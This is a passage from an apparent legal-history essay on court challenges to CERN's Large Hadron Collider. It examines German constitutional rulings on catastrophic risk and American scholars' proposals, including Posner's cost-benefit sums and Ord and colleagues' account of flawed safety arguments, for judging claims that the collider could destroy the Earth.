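After CERN's immunity ended Schröter's case in Zurich, she sued the German government as a German citizen. Article 2(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives everyone a right to life and physical integrity. The Federal Constitutional Court has held since the 1970s that this right both forbids officials to kill and requires the state to protect people from dangers that others create.

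According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Schröter wanted Germany to use its powers under international law to limit the collider's collisions to an energy that older accelerators had already reached, at least until someone had refuted the warnings empirically. The most powerful of these accelerators, at Fermilab, ran at about 2 TeV.

Germany had more influence over CERN than the United States did. *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008), a briefing for members of the German parliament, explained that each member state sends two delegates to the CERN Council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, who share a single vote. Germany paid about 20% of CERN's budget, so Lübbert expected it to have considerable influence on basic decisions, although no single government could dictate them. An order against Germany might therefore have had some effect, though it would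 not have guaranteed that the collider would run at a lower energy. The American judges could not say that an order against the Department of Energy might have any effect.

### The urgent application

Schröter applied to the Administrative Court in Cologne for an urgent temporary order. The court refused on 8 September 2008, two days before the first protons went round the ring. The Higher Administrative Court in Münster rejected her appeals on 11 November and ruled against her again on 17 December. By then, the magnet accident had shut down the collider.

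Unlike Judge Gillmor in Hawaii, these courts considered the danger. They held that harm to Schröter was not likely enough, but they based this mainly on what the German government had done. They reasoned that the science was extremely complex, and that the government had identified and assessed the risk as it was supposed to before deciding not to intervene. They saw no sign that it had ignored a relevant scenario from the outset.

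On 1 August 2008, KET, the national committee of German particle physicists, answered Otto Rössler's warnings in a public statement, *Der LHC ist sicher* ("The LHC is safe"). It described black holes that could swallow the Earth as "ausgeschlossen", or ruled out. German courts use the same word for the standard of safety they demand when the possible harm is extreme.

### A sliding scale

Schröter then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (2 BvR 2502/08). On 18 February 2010, a chamber of three judges declined to accept the complaint because they thought it had no prospect of success and raised no new constitutional question. Such a refusal does not formally bind other courts. But the judges gave detailed reasons, and theirs was the only court in the collider cases to explain how much certainty the law requires when the feared harm is the end of the world.

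The courts began with a rule from German police law. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. In exceptional cases, even a danger derived only from theory may count as an infringement of the right to life. The judges applied the rule to increasingly serious harms and set a lower limit below which it no longer holds.

| Claimed danger | What the state owes |
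|---|---|
| Harm to life or health | Protection once the harm is likely enough; the worse the harm, the lower the threshold |
| Serious harm to many people | Protection as soon as anyone can recognise a tendency towards the harm |
| Apocalyptic harm from a scientific project | The state of science and technology must "practically exclude" it |
| Hypothetical events beyond reasonable doubt | No protection: this is residual risk, which everyone must accept |

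One passage went further than the table suggests. Under it, the state had to take suitable precautions against a catastrophe if someone could explain clearly how it might happen, and if scientists either discussed the possibility or could not completely exclude it. If the state itself was helping to create the risk, it had to stop doing so. Germany was paying a fifth of CERN's costs, so this stricter duty could have applied to it.

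On paper, then, the law favoured Schröter. The difficulty with a sliding scale is what happens at the far end of it. The judges gave no formula, but a simple version would require action whenever the expected number of deaths reaches some fixed level c. With L for the number of deaths if the disaster happens, the probability that triggers the duty is

p = c ÷ L

As the harm L grows, the tolerated probability p shrinks towards zero. Adrian Kent had scaled the British nuclear-waste rules in the same way and arrived at 10⁻²² a year. No safety review can show that a risk is that small, because the chance of a mistake in the review is far larger. Under such a formula, anyone could stop any project by describing a large enough disaster.

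Residual risk is one of the two concepts the court used to prevent this. Quoting an earlier ruling, the judges described scientific knowledge as the latest state of "unrefuted possible error", since it is always open to correction. If the state had to rule out every conceivable outcome, large experiments in basic physics would hardly be possible, because their purpose is to test what nobody can yet predict. The Basic Law also protects freedom of research. The state may therefore support an experiment even though some uncertainty remains, and its citizens have to live with that uncertainty as part of life in a technological society.

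Rainer Plaga wrote that the collider carried "a residual catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that CERN's safety argument had failed to remove and that CERN ought to reduce. The phrase can mislead because in German law a residual risk is one that nobody has to do anything about.

The court's argument that "everyone must accept" the risk also works less well for a planetary risk than for a nuclear reactor. A society that builds power stations gets the electricity and bears most of the danger. If the collider destroyed the Earth, it would also kill billions of people in countries that had no vote at CERN and had never accepted its experiments. A German court, however, can only decide what Germany owes to people protected by the Basic Law.

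### Who weighs the science

The judges left the scientific dispute to the executive, meaning the government and its authorities. The executive must gather information as widely as possible, have experts analyse the risk and consider every tenable scientific view, though it need not follow all of them. Courts check whether it did this, but they may not replace its assessment with their own, because they cannot settle a scientific controversy.

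This division came from earlier cases. In 1983 the Constitutional Court turned away people who feared that American missiles stationed in West Germany would provoke a Soviet nuclear attack. In 2002 it rejected a complaint about radiation from a mobile-phone mast, holding that the state did not have to guard against a purely hypothetical hazard. In nuclear licensing, German courts ask whether the authority had enough data and avoided arbitrary assumptions.

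That review can still lead a court to annul a licence. In 2013 the Higher Administrative Court in Schleswig annulled the licence for a store of spent nuclear fuel at Brunsbüttel because the authority had not properly investigated threats such as a deliberate crash by a large airliner. The judges only had to identify what the authority had left out, without estimating how likely such a crash was.

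Schröter complained that the government had adopted the majority's view of the collider without checking it. The Constitutional Court ruled this complaint inadmissible because it did not identify a breach of constitutional law, and added that the Münster court had adequately reviewed the government's assessment anyway. The judges recorded the government's conclusion that science excluded any danger, but did not describe how the government had reached it. They gave this part of her case less attention than the physics, although it was the part a court was best equipped to check.

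### What a warning has to contain

The second device was a minimum standard for warnings. Before a complainant can accuse the state of neglecting its duty, she has to show that there is a danger, and she has to do so in a way that the court called "schlüssig", meaning coherent or conclusive. Schröter could not meet this burden by telling the state to disprove what she feared. The court then set out what a coherent warning needs:

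- It cannot rest on a general distrust of the laws of physics.
- It has to deal with counterexamples and with attempts to refute it.
- In a theoretically advanced science, it has to argue at an adequate professional level.
- Its supporting assumptions cannot contradict the established background knowledge of the field.
- The chain of causes has to be one that others can test independently, not one made up for the occasion.

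The last standard rules out a circular argument that the judges found in the complaint. Schröter had warned that the experiment might cause disasters, then offered those same disasters as evidence that it was dangerous. The judges wrote that if courts accepted this argument, anyone could stop any research project with a warning tailored to it, and officials could not tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies".

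The judges also found that one theorem she had submitted was irrelevant to the collider's safety, and that two other ideas, the "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", were by her own account neither published nor worked out even in outline. The judges named no scientist, but both ideas were Rössler's. Superfluidity was probably an answer to the argument from neutron stars. If matter inside such a star flows without friction, a black hole might pass through without slowing down, and the star's survival would not be evidence that the Earth is safe.

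The size of the feared harm did not lower these standards. A large possible harm obliges the state to act on a substantiated warning, but it does not make an unsubstantiated warning a reason to act. The sliding scale therefore applies only after the plaintiff has shown a connection between the experiment and the disaster that is at least hypothetically conceivable. The listed standards make this requirement much stricter than it sounds.

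News agencies summed up the result fairly well. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quoted the court as finding Schröter "unable to give a coherent account" of how her fears would come about. But that report and SBS News' *Woman fails to halt atom smasher* both said the court had cited "overwhelming" scientific opinion. The German word was "überwiegend", which means "predominant". The judges had described a majority and a minority of scientists, and thought the minority had shown only that nobody had yet refuted its models.

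Rössler did not change his approach. In an open letter to CERN's Council and member states, Rössler (2011) demanded "First clarification, then continuation" and promised to stand corrected if any scientist could falsify one of ten findings. He compared himself to the youngest ship's boy in the crow's nest, who must insist on a hearing if he thinks he sees something on the horizon. The comparison supports a duty to investigate, and the court agreed that officials must follow up relevant warnings. But Rössler wanted the collider stopped until someone had ruled out the danger, which the court had refused to order eleven months earlier.

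### Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich

The phrase "practically excluded" came from a 1978 ruling on the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, a type of reactor that makes plutonium as it runs. The Münster court, hearing a neighbour's suit, had asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act gave a sufficient legal basis for licensing such a plant. The Constitutional Court held that it did, reasoning that a law demanding absolute safety would forbid almost every technology. The Act could therefore permit a reactor if the state of science and technology practically excluded a serious accident.

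The second nuclear ruling, from 1979, concerned a power station at Mülheim-Kärlich on the Rhine. A woman who lived nearby complained that the authorities had licensed it improperly. She lost, but the court held that the licensing procedure itself helps protect the right to life, because it makes officials examine the dangers and lets neighbours raise objections.

Schröter could cite both rulings for the principle that the state must guard against rare but terrible accidents. The judges in 2010 replied that nobody had disputed the danger in either case. A reactor holds deadly radioactive material, and the question was whether engineers could keep it from escaping. At CERN, the two sides disagreed about whether the collider could produce anything dangerous in the first place. The Kentucky mining case differs from the collider cases in the same way.

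This distinction is sound, but less clear-cut than the judges made it. Everyone agreed that Kalkar's plutonium was lethal, but experts disagreed about whether a breeder's core could rearrange itself in an accident and explode with enough force to break open the reactor. They were disputing whether a particular disaster was physically possible. Whether the danger counts as undisputed therefore depends on whether it means the plutonium or the explosion that would release it. The better reason for treating the cases differently is that physicists have measured the materials and reactions involved in reactor accidents, while no one has ever observed a stable microscopic black hole.

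Another difference from the nuclear cases did not favour the government. German courts defer to nuclear regulators because a regulator has examined the plant under a statute that requires protection up to the latest state of science, but no German authority had licensed the collider. According to Lübbert, the environmental reviews under Swiss and French law could cover only conventional problems such as air pollution, waste water, noise and lorry traffic. The Constitutional Court therefore borrowed its deference from a system in which officials had to study the risk before a plant started operating, and applied it to a machine that no such system covered. Schröter also had no procedure for raising objections like the one at Mülheim-Kärlich.

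### Does coherence bring probability back?

The court said it had no power to decide which physicists were right. But it also required people who warn of a danger to respect established knowledge and argue at a professional level, and someone has to judge whether they do. A critic could say that the judges rejected Schröter's warning because they thought it too improbable, but described their decision as something else.

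This criticism fails for most of the standards. A judge can read a warning and see whether it answers the published objections. A judge also needs no physics to notice that a complaint cites unpublished ideas, or that its only evidence of danger is the alleged danger itself. Courts apply similar tests to any expert witness, and a plaintiff with a very improbable theory could pass them.

To apply the standard on established knowledge, a judge has to know what physicists regard as settled and decide whether the new claim contradicts that or merely goes beyond it. When the judges said that one theorem did not matter to the collider's safety, they made a scientific finding, or adopted someone else's. The standard also makes early warnings likely to fail in court. In 1999 physicists considered it settled that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole, but that view lasted only two years.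 A plaintiff who raised the possibility in 1999 would have had to rely on new theories of extra dimensions, and nobody had yet worked out in detail how a collider might make black holes under them. The court would probably have dismissed her case. Physicists soon took the possibility of black holes seriously, though not the possibility that they would end the world.

Plaga's paper shows the difficulty more clearly. He answered the best safety argument in detail, started from a published model and gave figures that others could check. The paper seems to meet all the minimum standards, at least as it stood in August 2008. The 2009 reply to his first argument left his second, that nobody can reliably predict how the smallest black holes behave.

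The court's reasoning supports opposite conclusions about Plaga's second argument. In the passage about catastrophes, the court said the state must take precautions against a possible harm if others can follow the reasoning behind it and experts cannot completely exclude it. A few paragraphs later, the judges wrote that a purely theoretical opposing view does not create objective doubt merely because the majority cannot falsify it. Plaga's argument fits the first passage because experts had not excluded the possibility he raised, but it also fits the second because he had no theory of what such black holes would do.

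One way to reconcile the passages is to require plaintiffs to explain how the harm would happen, not just point to a gap in the reasons for thinking it won't. That would defeat Plaga's second argument, and it is probably what the judges meant. But plaintiffs would find this requirement hardest to meet for the technologies that are least understood. The Federal Administrative Court had been more cautious in a 1985 ruling on a planned reactor at Wyhl, which held that nuclear authorities must also consider harms that they cannot exclude only because scientists can neither confirm nor rule out a causal link. The judges in 2010 cited the Wyhl ruling for the limits on what courts may review, but did not discuss this part of it.

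### The hearing in Cologne

Schröter's main lawsuit (13 K 5693/08) remained pending in Cologne until the court decided it on 27 January 2011. The most detailed account of the hearing is *German Court Calls for Collider Safety Conference*, by the campaign group LHC Safety Review. Rössler debated two physicists who spoke for CERN, Voss and Ringwald, for three hours. No other collider suit seems to have reached a hearing where scientists argued about the physics before a judge.

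The court rejected the claim because the dangers that Schröter described were still only theoretical. Her lawyer, Olaf Möhring, objected that the safety reports relied on theories too. He was only partly right, because the reports also used observations of white dwarfs and results from RHIC. But the Constitutional Court's decision allowed that a danger derived purely from theory can sometimes trigger the duty to protect. The theoretical nature of the dangers was therefore not enough on its own to reject the claim, and the court should have asked whether the theory was coherent.

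The presiding judge, Hans-Martin Niemeier, also said that "it should be possible" to discuss the 2003 and 2008 safety reports at a conference. LHC Safety Review presented this as the first time a court had called for specific steps to investigate the collider, but the words it quoted are milder than that and did not oblige the government to do anything. No such conference seems to have taken place. The idea was still sensible, because a conference would have cost little, would not have delayed the collider, and would have given critics the kind of hearing that neighbours get when a German authority licenses a reactor.

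The Münster court rejected the appeal on 16 October 2012. According to *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012), the judges noted that CERN's own reports ruled out any danger to life, and found "no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports". Live Science quoted a machine-translated notice from the state's justice ministry that described a hazard as "impossible" according to the state of science. The original word was probably "ausgeschlossen" again. If so, the court applied the standard from Kalkar and found that the collider met it.

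By October 2012 the collider had been running for two and a half years at energies well above the limit Schröter wanted. The Constitutional Court had foreseen this delay when it agreed to consider the urgent application first. The Earth had survived, but that did not yet disprove her worst case, in which the planet had less than five years left.

### May a state rely on the project's own reports?

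CERN appointed the panels that wrote both of the CERN reports the Münster court relied on. Lübbert noted that five of the six physicists on the 2003 panel worked at institutions outside CERN. The 2008 panel, whose review CERN commissioned partly to answer its critics, was less independent. All five members, including Ellis and Giudice, gave CERN's Theory Division as their address, although one, Igor Tkachev, had a permanent post at the Russian Academy of Sciences.

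In the month of the Constitutional Court's decision, John Ellis, who had helped write CERN's safety review, told Physics World that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* treats the remark as apparent confirmation that CERN's reviewers had lacked detachment. Ellis may have meant that the cosmic-ray argument had settled the matter long ago, so each new scare would get the same answer. Even so, a government should not treat a review as an independent check if one of its writers knew the result in advance.

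There are still good reasons to use the reports. CERN published them, so anyone could look for mistakes, and hostile readers did. In May 2008 CERN told Lübbert that outside experts were checking every statement in the draft. Another reason is that the people who understand the subject best work at CERN or with it. Lübbert thought the critics' wish for a neutral review was understandable but could be met only in part, because the field is so specialised. His own briefing was a modest outside check. He was a physicist employed by parliament, and after going through four disaster scenarios he concluded that in all likelihood there was no concrete danger. He finished the revised version three days before the first Cologne ruling.

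But parliament's research service does not speak for the government, and the duty to assess the risk fell on the government. Germany also had an interest in the answer, because it had helped pay for the collider and its physicists planned to use it. The Constitutional Court had written that a state that takes part in creating a catastrophic risk has a stricter duty than one that merely fails to prevent it. It would follow that such a state should get at least one opinion from people whose careers do not depend on the project. Specialists in gravity or astrophysics could have provided one, and CERN had turned to a gravity expert, Hermann Nicolai, for a reply to Rössler. The judges did not draw this conclusion. They allowed the government to rely on established scientific knowledge and did not ask who had summarised it.

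Because the warning was not coherent, they also left open whether the duty to protect applies at all when the danger comes from an international organisation that Germany belongs to.

### The 2021 climate decision

The Constitutional Court returned to large and uncertain dangers on 24 March 2021, in a case usually called *Neubauer* after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer. Complainants in Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal argued that the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 did too little to cut emissions.

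Three parts of the decision would have helped Schröter. The court let individuals in Germany complain about a harm that affects practically everyone, because a danger to many people is still a danger to each of them. It held that Germany must act even though it cannot stop climate change alone, and that the state must also seek an international solution, which is close to what she had wanted Germany to do with its vote at CERN. Finally, it read Article 20a of the Basic Law, which protects the natural foundations of life for future generations too, as requiring the legislature to take account of reliable indications of serious or irreversible harm even when the causes are scientifically uncertain.

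The word "reliable" keeps much of the 2010 threshold in place. The court had the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the German government accepted their main findings. A complainant with unpublished ideas about atto-quasars would have fared no better than under the 2010 test.

The claim based on the duty to protect failed even with that evidence. *Mit dem Klima lässt sich nicht verhandeln*, Müller-Franken's German legal commentary on the decision, explains that the legislature breaches this duty only if it does nothing or if its measures are completely inadequate. Germany had passed a climate law with targets, so it had not breached the duty.

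The complainants in Germany won on another ground. The Act allowed such high emissions until 2030 that later governments would have to restrict people's freedom drastically to stay within the country's remaining carbon budget. The court held that the legislature had to spread this burden more fairly over time. Schröter could not have used this argument, because a collider uses up no such budget. She would still have had to rely on the duty to protect, and to show that the government had done practically nothing, even though it had read and accepted CERN's reports.

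## 2004 to 2010: proposals for deciding such a case on its merits

No American judge ever had to decide whether the collider was dangerous, but a few scholars worked out how one could. Johnson made the most detailed attempt in a 2009 article. He goes through the methods judges normally use, argues that each fails when the alleged harm is the end of the world, and proposes that judges examine the scientists instead of the equations.

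### The injunction test before and after *Winter*

Johnson uses the version of the preliminary-injunction test most favorable to plaintiffs, in which they need only raise "serious questions" if the balance of hardship tips sharply their way. CERN could ask the judge to discount the plaintiffs' hardship for its low probability, but a loss this large would remain enormous after almost any discount. The case would therefore depend on whether the questions were serious. Johnson thinks even a judge who can't follow the physics could sometimes decide this. If CERN failed to answer a criticism simple enough for a layperson to understand, the judge could treat that as a serious question. Johnson thinks CERN arguably failed to answer such a criticism from Rainer Plaga's paper.

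The rulings he cites for this version of the test date from 1973 to 2007. In November 2008, about seven weeks after Judge Gillmor dismissed the Hawaii suit, the Supreme Court made the test harder to meet in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. Environmental groups said the Navy's sonar off southern California injured whales, and they wanted its use restricted until the Navy had written an environmental impact statement. The lower courts had required a plaintiff with a strong legal case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely without the injunction.

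This is a serious problem for anyone suing to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. Under the old approach, the size of the harm could make up for its low probability. On a literal reading of *Winter*, a judge could not stop an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the planet, because the destruction would not be likely.

Appeals courts disagreed about how much of the old test survived. The Fourth Circuit abandoned it in 2009. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Hawaii, decided in 2010 that serious questions about the merits could still be enough, but only if the plaintiff also showed that irreparable harm was likely. A plaintiff in Honolulu could therefore still meet the merits requirement by raising a serious question about whether NEPA applied to the collider, but would also have to show that a black hole was likely to destroy the Earth. The plaintiff's best response might be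 to argue that the harm is exposure to the risk, since that exposure is certain once the beams collide, but a judge would probably answer that this makes the word "likely" meaningless.

### Experts with something to lose

A judge who can't evaluate the physics would normally turn to expert witnesses. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges must keep unreliable scientific testimony out of court. The decision lists several factors to consider, including whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field generally accepts it.

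Johnson argues that testing Plaga's theory leads to an absurdity, because the only way to confirm it is to destroy the court, the parties and the planet, and years of safe running would not prove that the next collision was safe. He overstates this a little. The safety argument can be tested without endangering anyone. It predicts that old white dwarfs of the right kind exist, and a search that found none would have counted against it.

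Peer review appears to favour CERN, since Giddings and Mangano published in *Physical Review D* and Plaga only posted his paper online. But under *Daubert*, peer review matters because it exposes mistakes, and Johnson notes that physicists did examine Plaga's paper closely. General acceptance favours CERN overwhelmingly, but Johnson gives it almost no weight because the complaint in such a case is that the physics community has misjudged the risk of its own experiment. If most physicists had accepted the warnings, nobody would have built the collider and there would be no lawsuit.

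Keeping out all testimony about particle physics wouldn't help either. The plaintiffs need the same kind of theory to argue that a collider might make black holes, so they would lose by default.

Federal judges can also appoint their own experts. In 1996 the judge overseeing thousands of claims over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists to review the evidence. For the collider, a judge could have looked for specialists in white dwarfs or general relativity. Johnson's point that every expert has a personal stake is strong for particle physicists but much weaker for astronomers, whose careers did not depend on the machine.

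### Posner's sum

American judges sometimes decide whether a defendant was careless by comparing costs. Judge Learned Hand put the idea as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is worth taking if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it would cause. If the end of the world is an infinite loss, the formula is useless. Giddings and Mangano's phrase "no risk of any significance whatsoever" could mean a probability of zero or, say, one in a trillion. With an infinite L, Johnson points out, the first reading makes the collider free of risk and the second makes it infinitely costly.

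Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, avoided this in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* by putting a price on human extinction. Economists who study the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs have valued a life at around $5 million. Posner used $50,000 because he expected people to ask for disproportionately little for bearing a tiny risk. He multiplied this by 6 billion people and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which gave $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting.

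Posner was assessing RHIC, the Long Island accelerator. He put the risk at 1 in 10 million a year for ten years and the cost of building and running the machine at $1.7 billion. He assumed that its discoveries would be worth $250 million a year, a figure he admitted to having "plucked" out of the air and considered far too generous. Over ten years, after discounting, that comes to $2.1 billion. In billions of dollars, the net benefit is

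2.1 − 1.7 − (10⁻⁷ × 10 × 500,000) = −0.1

On this basis Posner suggested that RHIC might not be worth running. Johnson repeated the sum with $350 million a year in benefits and $35,000 per life, which he thought just as defensible:

3.0 − 1.7 − (10⁻⁷ × 10 × 180,000) ≈ 1.1

On Johnson's figures, RHIC looks well worth its cost. His loss estimate of $180 trillion seems to leave out Posner's doubling for future generations. Restoring it raises the loss to about $350 trillion and lowers the result to about $0.95 billion, which doesn't affect his point. The change in benefits accounts for $0.9 billion of the $1.2 billion difference between his result and Posner's. Posner's total was so close to zero that a 5% increase in the benefits would have reversed its sign.

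The other inputs can move the answer much further. The last three rows of the table keep Posner's figures but change one of them.

| Inputs | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Johnson's | $0.18 billion | +$1.1 billion |
| $5 million per life, ignoring future generations | $30 billion | −$29.6 billion |
| Risk equal to the supernova bound, 1 in 50 million over ten years | $0.01 billion | +$0.39 billion |
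| Risk equal to the weakest Moon bound, 1 in 100,000 | $5 billion | −$4.6 billion |

Johnson sees no reason to value a life at less because the risk to it is small, since death is the same loss however unlikely the accident that caused it. He then shows that the dollar value of human extinction depends heavily on how it is calculated. Counting every year of human life until the Sun destroys the Earth gives about $4 × 10²⁴. But the American common law of accidents awards nothing for death itself, so the damages for a quick end of the world might be zero.

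He concludes that cost-benefit analysis does little to clarify the case. It clearly can't give a judge an answer to the nearest hundred million dollars, but it can show the level of risk at which a project breaks even. With Posner's other figures, RHIC breaks even if the total risk is about 1 in 1.25 million. A judge could then ask whether the evidence puts the risk well below that. CERN would say that it does, by a very wide margin, so the next problem is how far a judge should trust such a small estimate.

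### When the safety report may be wrong

CERN avoided giving a numerical probability of disaster for the LHC. According to Johnson's later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said that officials had instructions to describe the probability as zero, not as very small. John Ellis answered "Absolutely" when a colleague remarked, after a talk Ellis gave in 2008, that he had wisely avoided the word "probability".

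At an Oxford conference that year, Michelangelo Mangano did mention a chance of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed dangerous black holes at the LHC. If the calculation is right, this number measures how strongly the star's survival counts against such black holes.

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined that proviso. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it, a safety report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

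P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term is the report's figure multiplied by the chance that the report is right. The second is the chance of disaster if the report is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong.

Suppose that a report puts the odds at one in a billion. It looks solid, so there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even then the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand:

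(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Lowering the reported figure further would barely change the result.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Physicists may be more careful, but the argument behind the supernova bound on strangelets has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. That is far higher than the risk of two in a billion a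 year it was meant to establish.

A calculation can also be wrong because the theory or model behind it is wrong. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, a figure that was far too low because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients.

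Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the probability of it destroying a world of 6.5 billion people must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality contains a serious error, the chance of disaster if the LHC's argument had such an error would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without an argument, and concluded that the 2008 report should not settle the question.

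However, their conclusion depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and a flaw does not make disaster likely. In the one-in-a-billion example, if that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is only two in a billion, about double the reported figure. The formula is right, but nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster after a flaw, which is the number that matters most in it.

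The LHC's record suggests the number is small. Two earlier arguments about black holes ran into trouble, in 2001 and 2004, but each time there were other reasons to think the machine safe. Ord and colleagues themselves praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers, so that an error in one leaves the others intact. Even if every layer failed, the collider could make a black hole only if space had extra dimensions of the right kind. An allowance of 0.15% therefore seems generous. Still, CERN had not put numbers on this argument, and a judge would be right to treat any figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ as a statement about the calculation rather than the world.

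### Would this reasoning stop everything?

If a tiny chance of error is enough to worry about, any action may seem unsafe. Physicists often made this point by noting that quantum mechanics gives almost any event a probability above zero. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist at Princeton, told the New York Times that there was a minuscule chance the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up".

Johnson calls the dragon a straw man because the critics had named a mechanism, from published theory about this particular machine, rather than relying on the general truth that anything might happen. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't end the world, but without a mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to, so the two fears cancel out.

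That works for pencils and dragons, but not when someone invents a mechanism. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger can demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster, because the size of the threat outweighs any doubt about it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should assess such risks, responds partly by looking at the people who raise the alarm. The German constitutional judges had dealt with the problem by requiring a warning to be coherent before they gave weight to the size of the harm. An American judge would need a similar filter, because neither the formula nor the "serious questions" test contains one.

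### Judging the scientists

Johnson's own filter works on the people who say that an experiment is safe. Judges are not good at physics, he argues, but they spend their working lives deciding whom to believe. He draws on the official inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that broke the shuttle's heat shield. He would have a judge ask four questions, and thinks a bad enough answer to any one of them could justify an injunction:

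- Is the underlying theory too new or unsettled to rely on?
- How likely is it that the work contains ordinary mistakes?
- Could group pressure or self-deception have hidden a danger?
- Do the people vouching for safety gain from the answer?

Johnson thinks CERN does badly on theory. Its reasons for ruling out a black-hole disaster had changed twice in under ten years, and Ellis himself called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject". Don Lincoln, a Fermilab physicist who defended the LHC, wrote that nobody knows how gravity works at the smallest scales, yet put the risk at "precisely zero". Cartlidge reports Ellis's answer that each new speculation "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument", which has not changed. But the theories that allow black holes at the LHC are as new and unsettled as the arguments against the danger, so a judge who distrusts new theory also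 has less reason to believe in the danger, a difficulty Johnson doesn't address.

Johnson applies the question about mistakes to the eight white dwarfs. For five of them, Giddings and Mangano cite a single paper from 2007, so one faulty set of observations could leave the argument resting on three stars. The astronomers who made the measurements did not know that anyone would use them to assess a risk to the planet. Johnson also points to assumptions in the calculation, such as that a black hole inside the Earth would absorb protons and neutrons but not electrons. He doesn't claim that any of these are wrong. James Gillies, CERN's head of communications, replied that the safety work had been peer reviewed, that CERN's Scientific Policy Committee consists of outside scientists and that the governments on the Council must approve the laboratory's operations. These checks make an obvious blunder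 much less likely, though few of the people involved would have had both the skill and the motive to search the paper closely for errors.

Johnson bases his discussion of group pressure on the work of the psychologist Irving Janis, who developed a theory of "groupthink" to explain how John F. Kennedy's clever advisers approved the disastrous 1961 invasion of Cuba. Janis thought the danger was greatest in close-knit groups that are cut off from outsiders and whose leaders already prefer one answer. Sharon Traweek, an anthropologist who studied particle physicists, described a similar community. A physicist with private doubts also had little reason to voice them, since he would look foolish if the collider proved safe and would not live to benefit from being right if it didn't.

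Johnson's direct evidence of pressure at CERN is thin. At the 2008 talk, Ellis asked anyone who thought that microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then added, with a laugh, "Don't forget, I got this laser here." Johnson takes this as a warning to dissenters, but it sounds like a joke about a laser pointer. He would want a court to question CERN's physicists under oath and order CERN to hand over internal documents. That could produce much better evidence, if a court had power over CERN.

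Johnson's strongest argument concerns the reviewers' self-interest. A drug company would face an outcry if it offered a safety review by five of its own staff, based on a paper by one of them and a scientist about to take up a visiting post there. CERN's 2008 review fits that description closely, although Cartlidge counts one member of the panel as an outsider. Three of the four physicists who reviewed RHIC planned to run experiments on it. Defenders of the LHC replied that physicists love their children too. Johnson accepts that none of them would knowingly destroy the world, but thinks they might tolerate a larger risk than the public would. As evidence, he cites the first RHIC report, which called a bound on the risk comfortable. He gives that bound as one in 5,000.

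In his later chapter, Johnson also proposes checking for this kind of bias by comparing what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about other people's risks. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall wrote that the chance of dangerous black holes was too small to matter. In the same book, she criticised financial experts for ignoring unlikely events, missing flaws in their assumptions and having conflicts of interest. She admitted she did not quite know how to reconcile the two positions.

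Ellis said that Johnson's article read like the prosecution in a Perry Mason trial. He also corrected its claim that the LHC would create particles unseen since the Big Bang, since cosmic rays make them all the time. Lincoln feared that a trial would give weak arguments as much time as strong ones, and that the fate of an experiment might depend on "a silver tongue". Both men thought a court could not avoid asking whether the science was right.

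They have a point, because Johnson's questions measure how far to trust CERN's assurance, not how dangerous the machine is. Almost any ambitious project at the edge of knowledge would do badly on them, because its theory is new, its calculations are long and the people who understand it want it to go ahead. A judge who has discounted the assurance still needs some reason to think the danger is real. Johnson partly concedes this. He wrote that he was not really afraid of the collider and was agnostic about stopping it, and in the later chapter he wrote that flaws in the safety case would not make the LHC dangerous. But he still called the disaster scenarios "hypothetical but scientifically plausible" in his 2022 proposal for a book on the subject.

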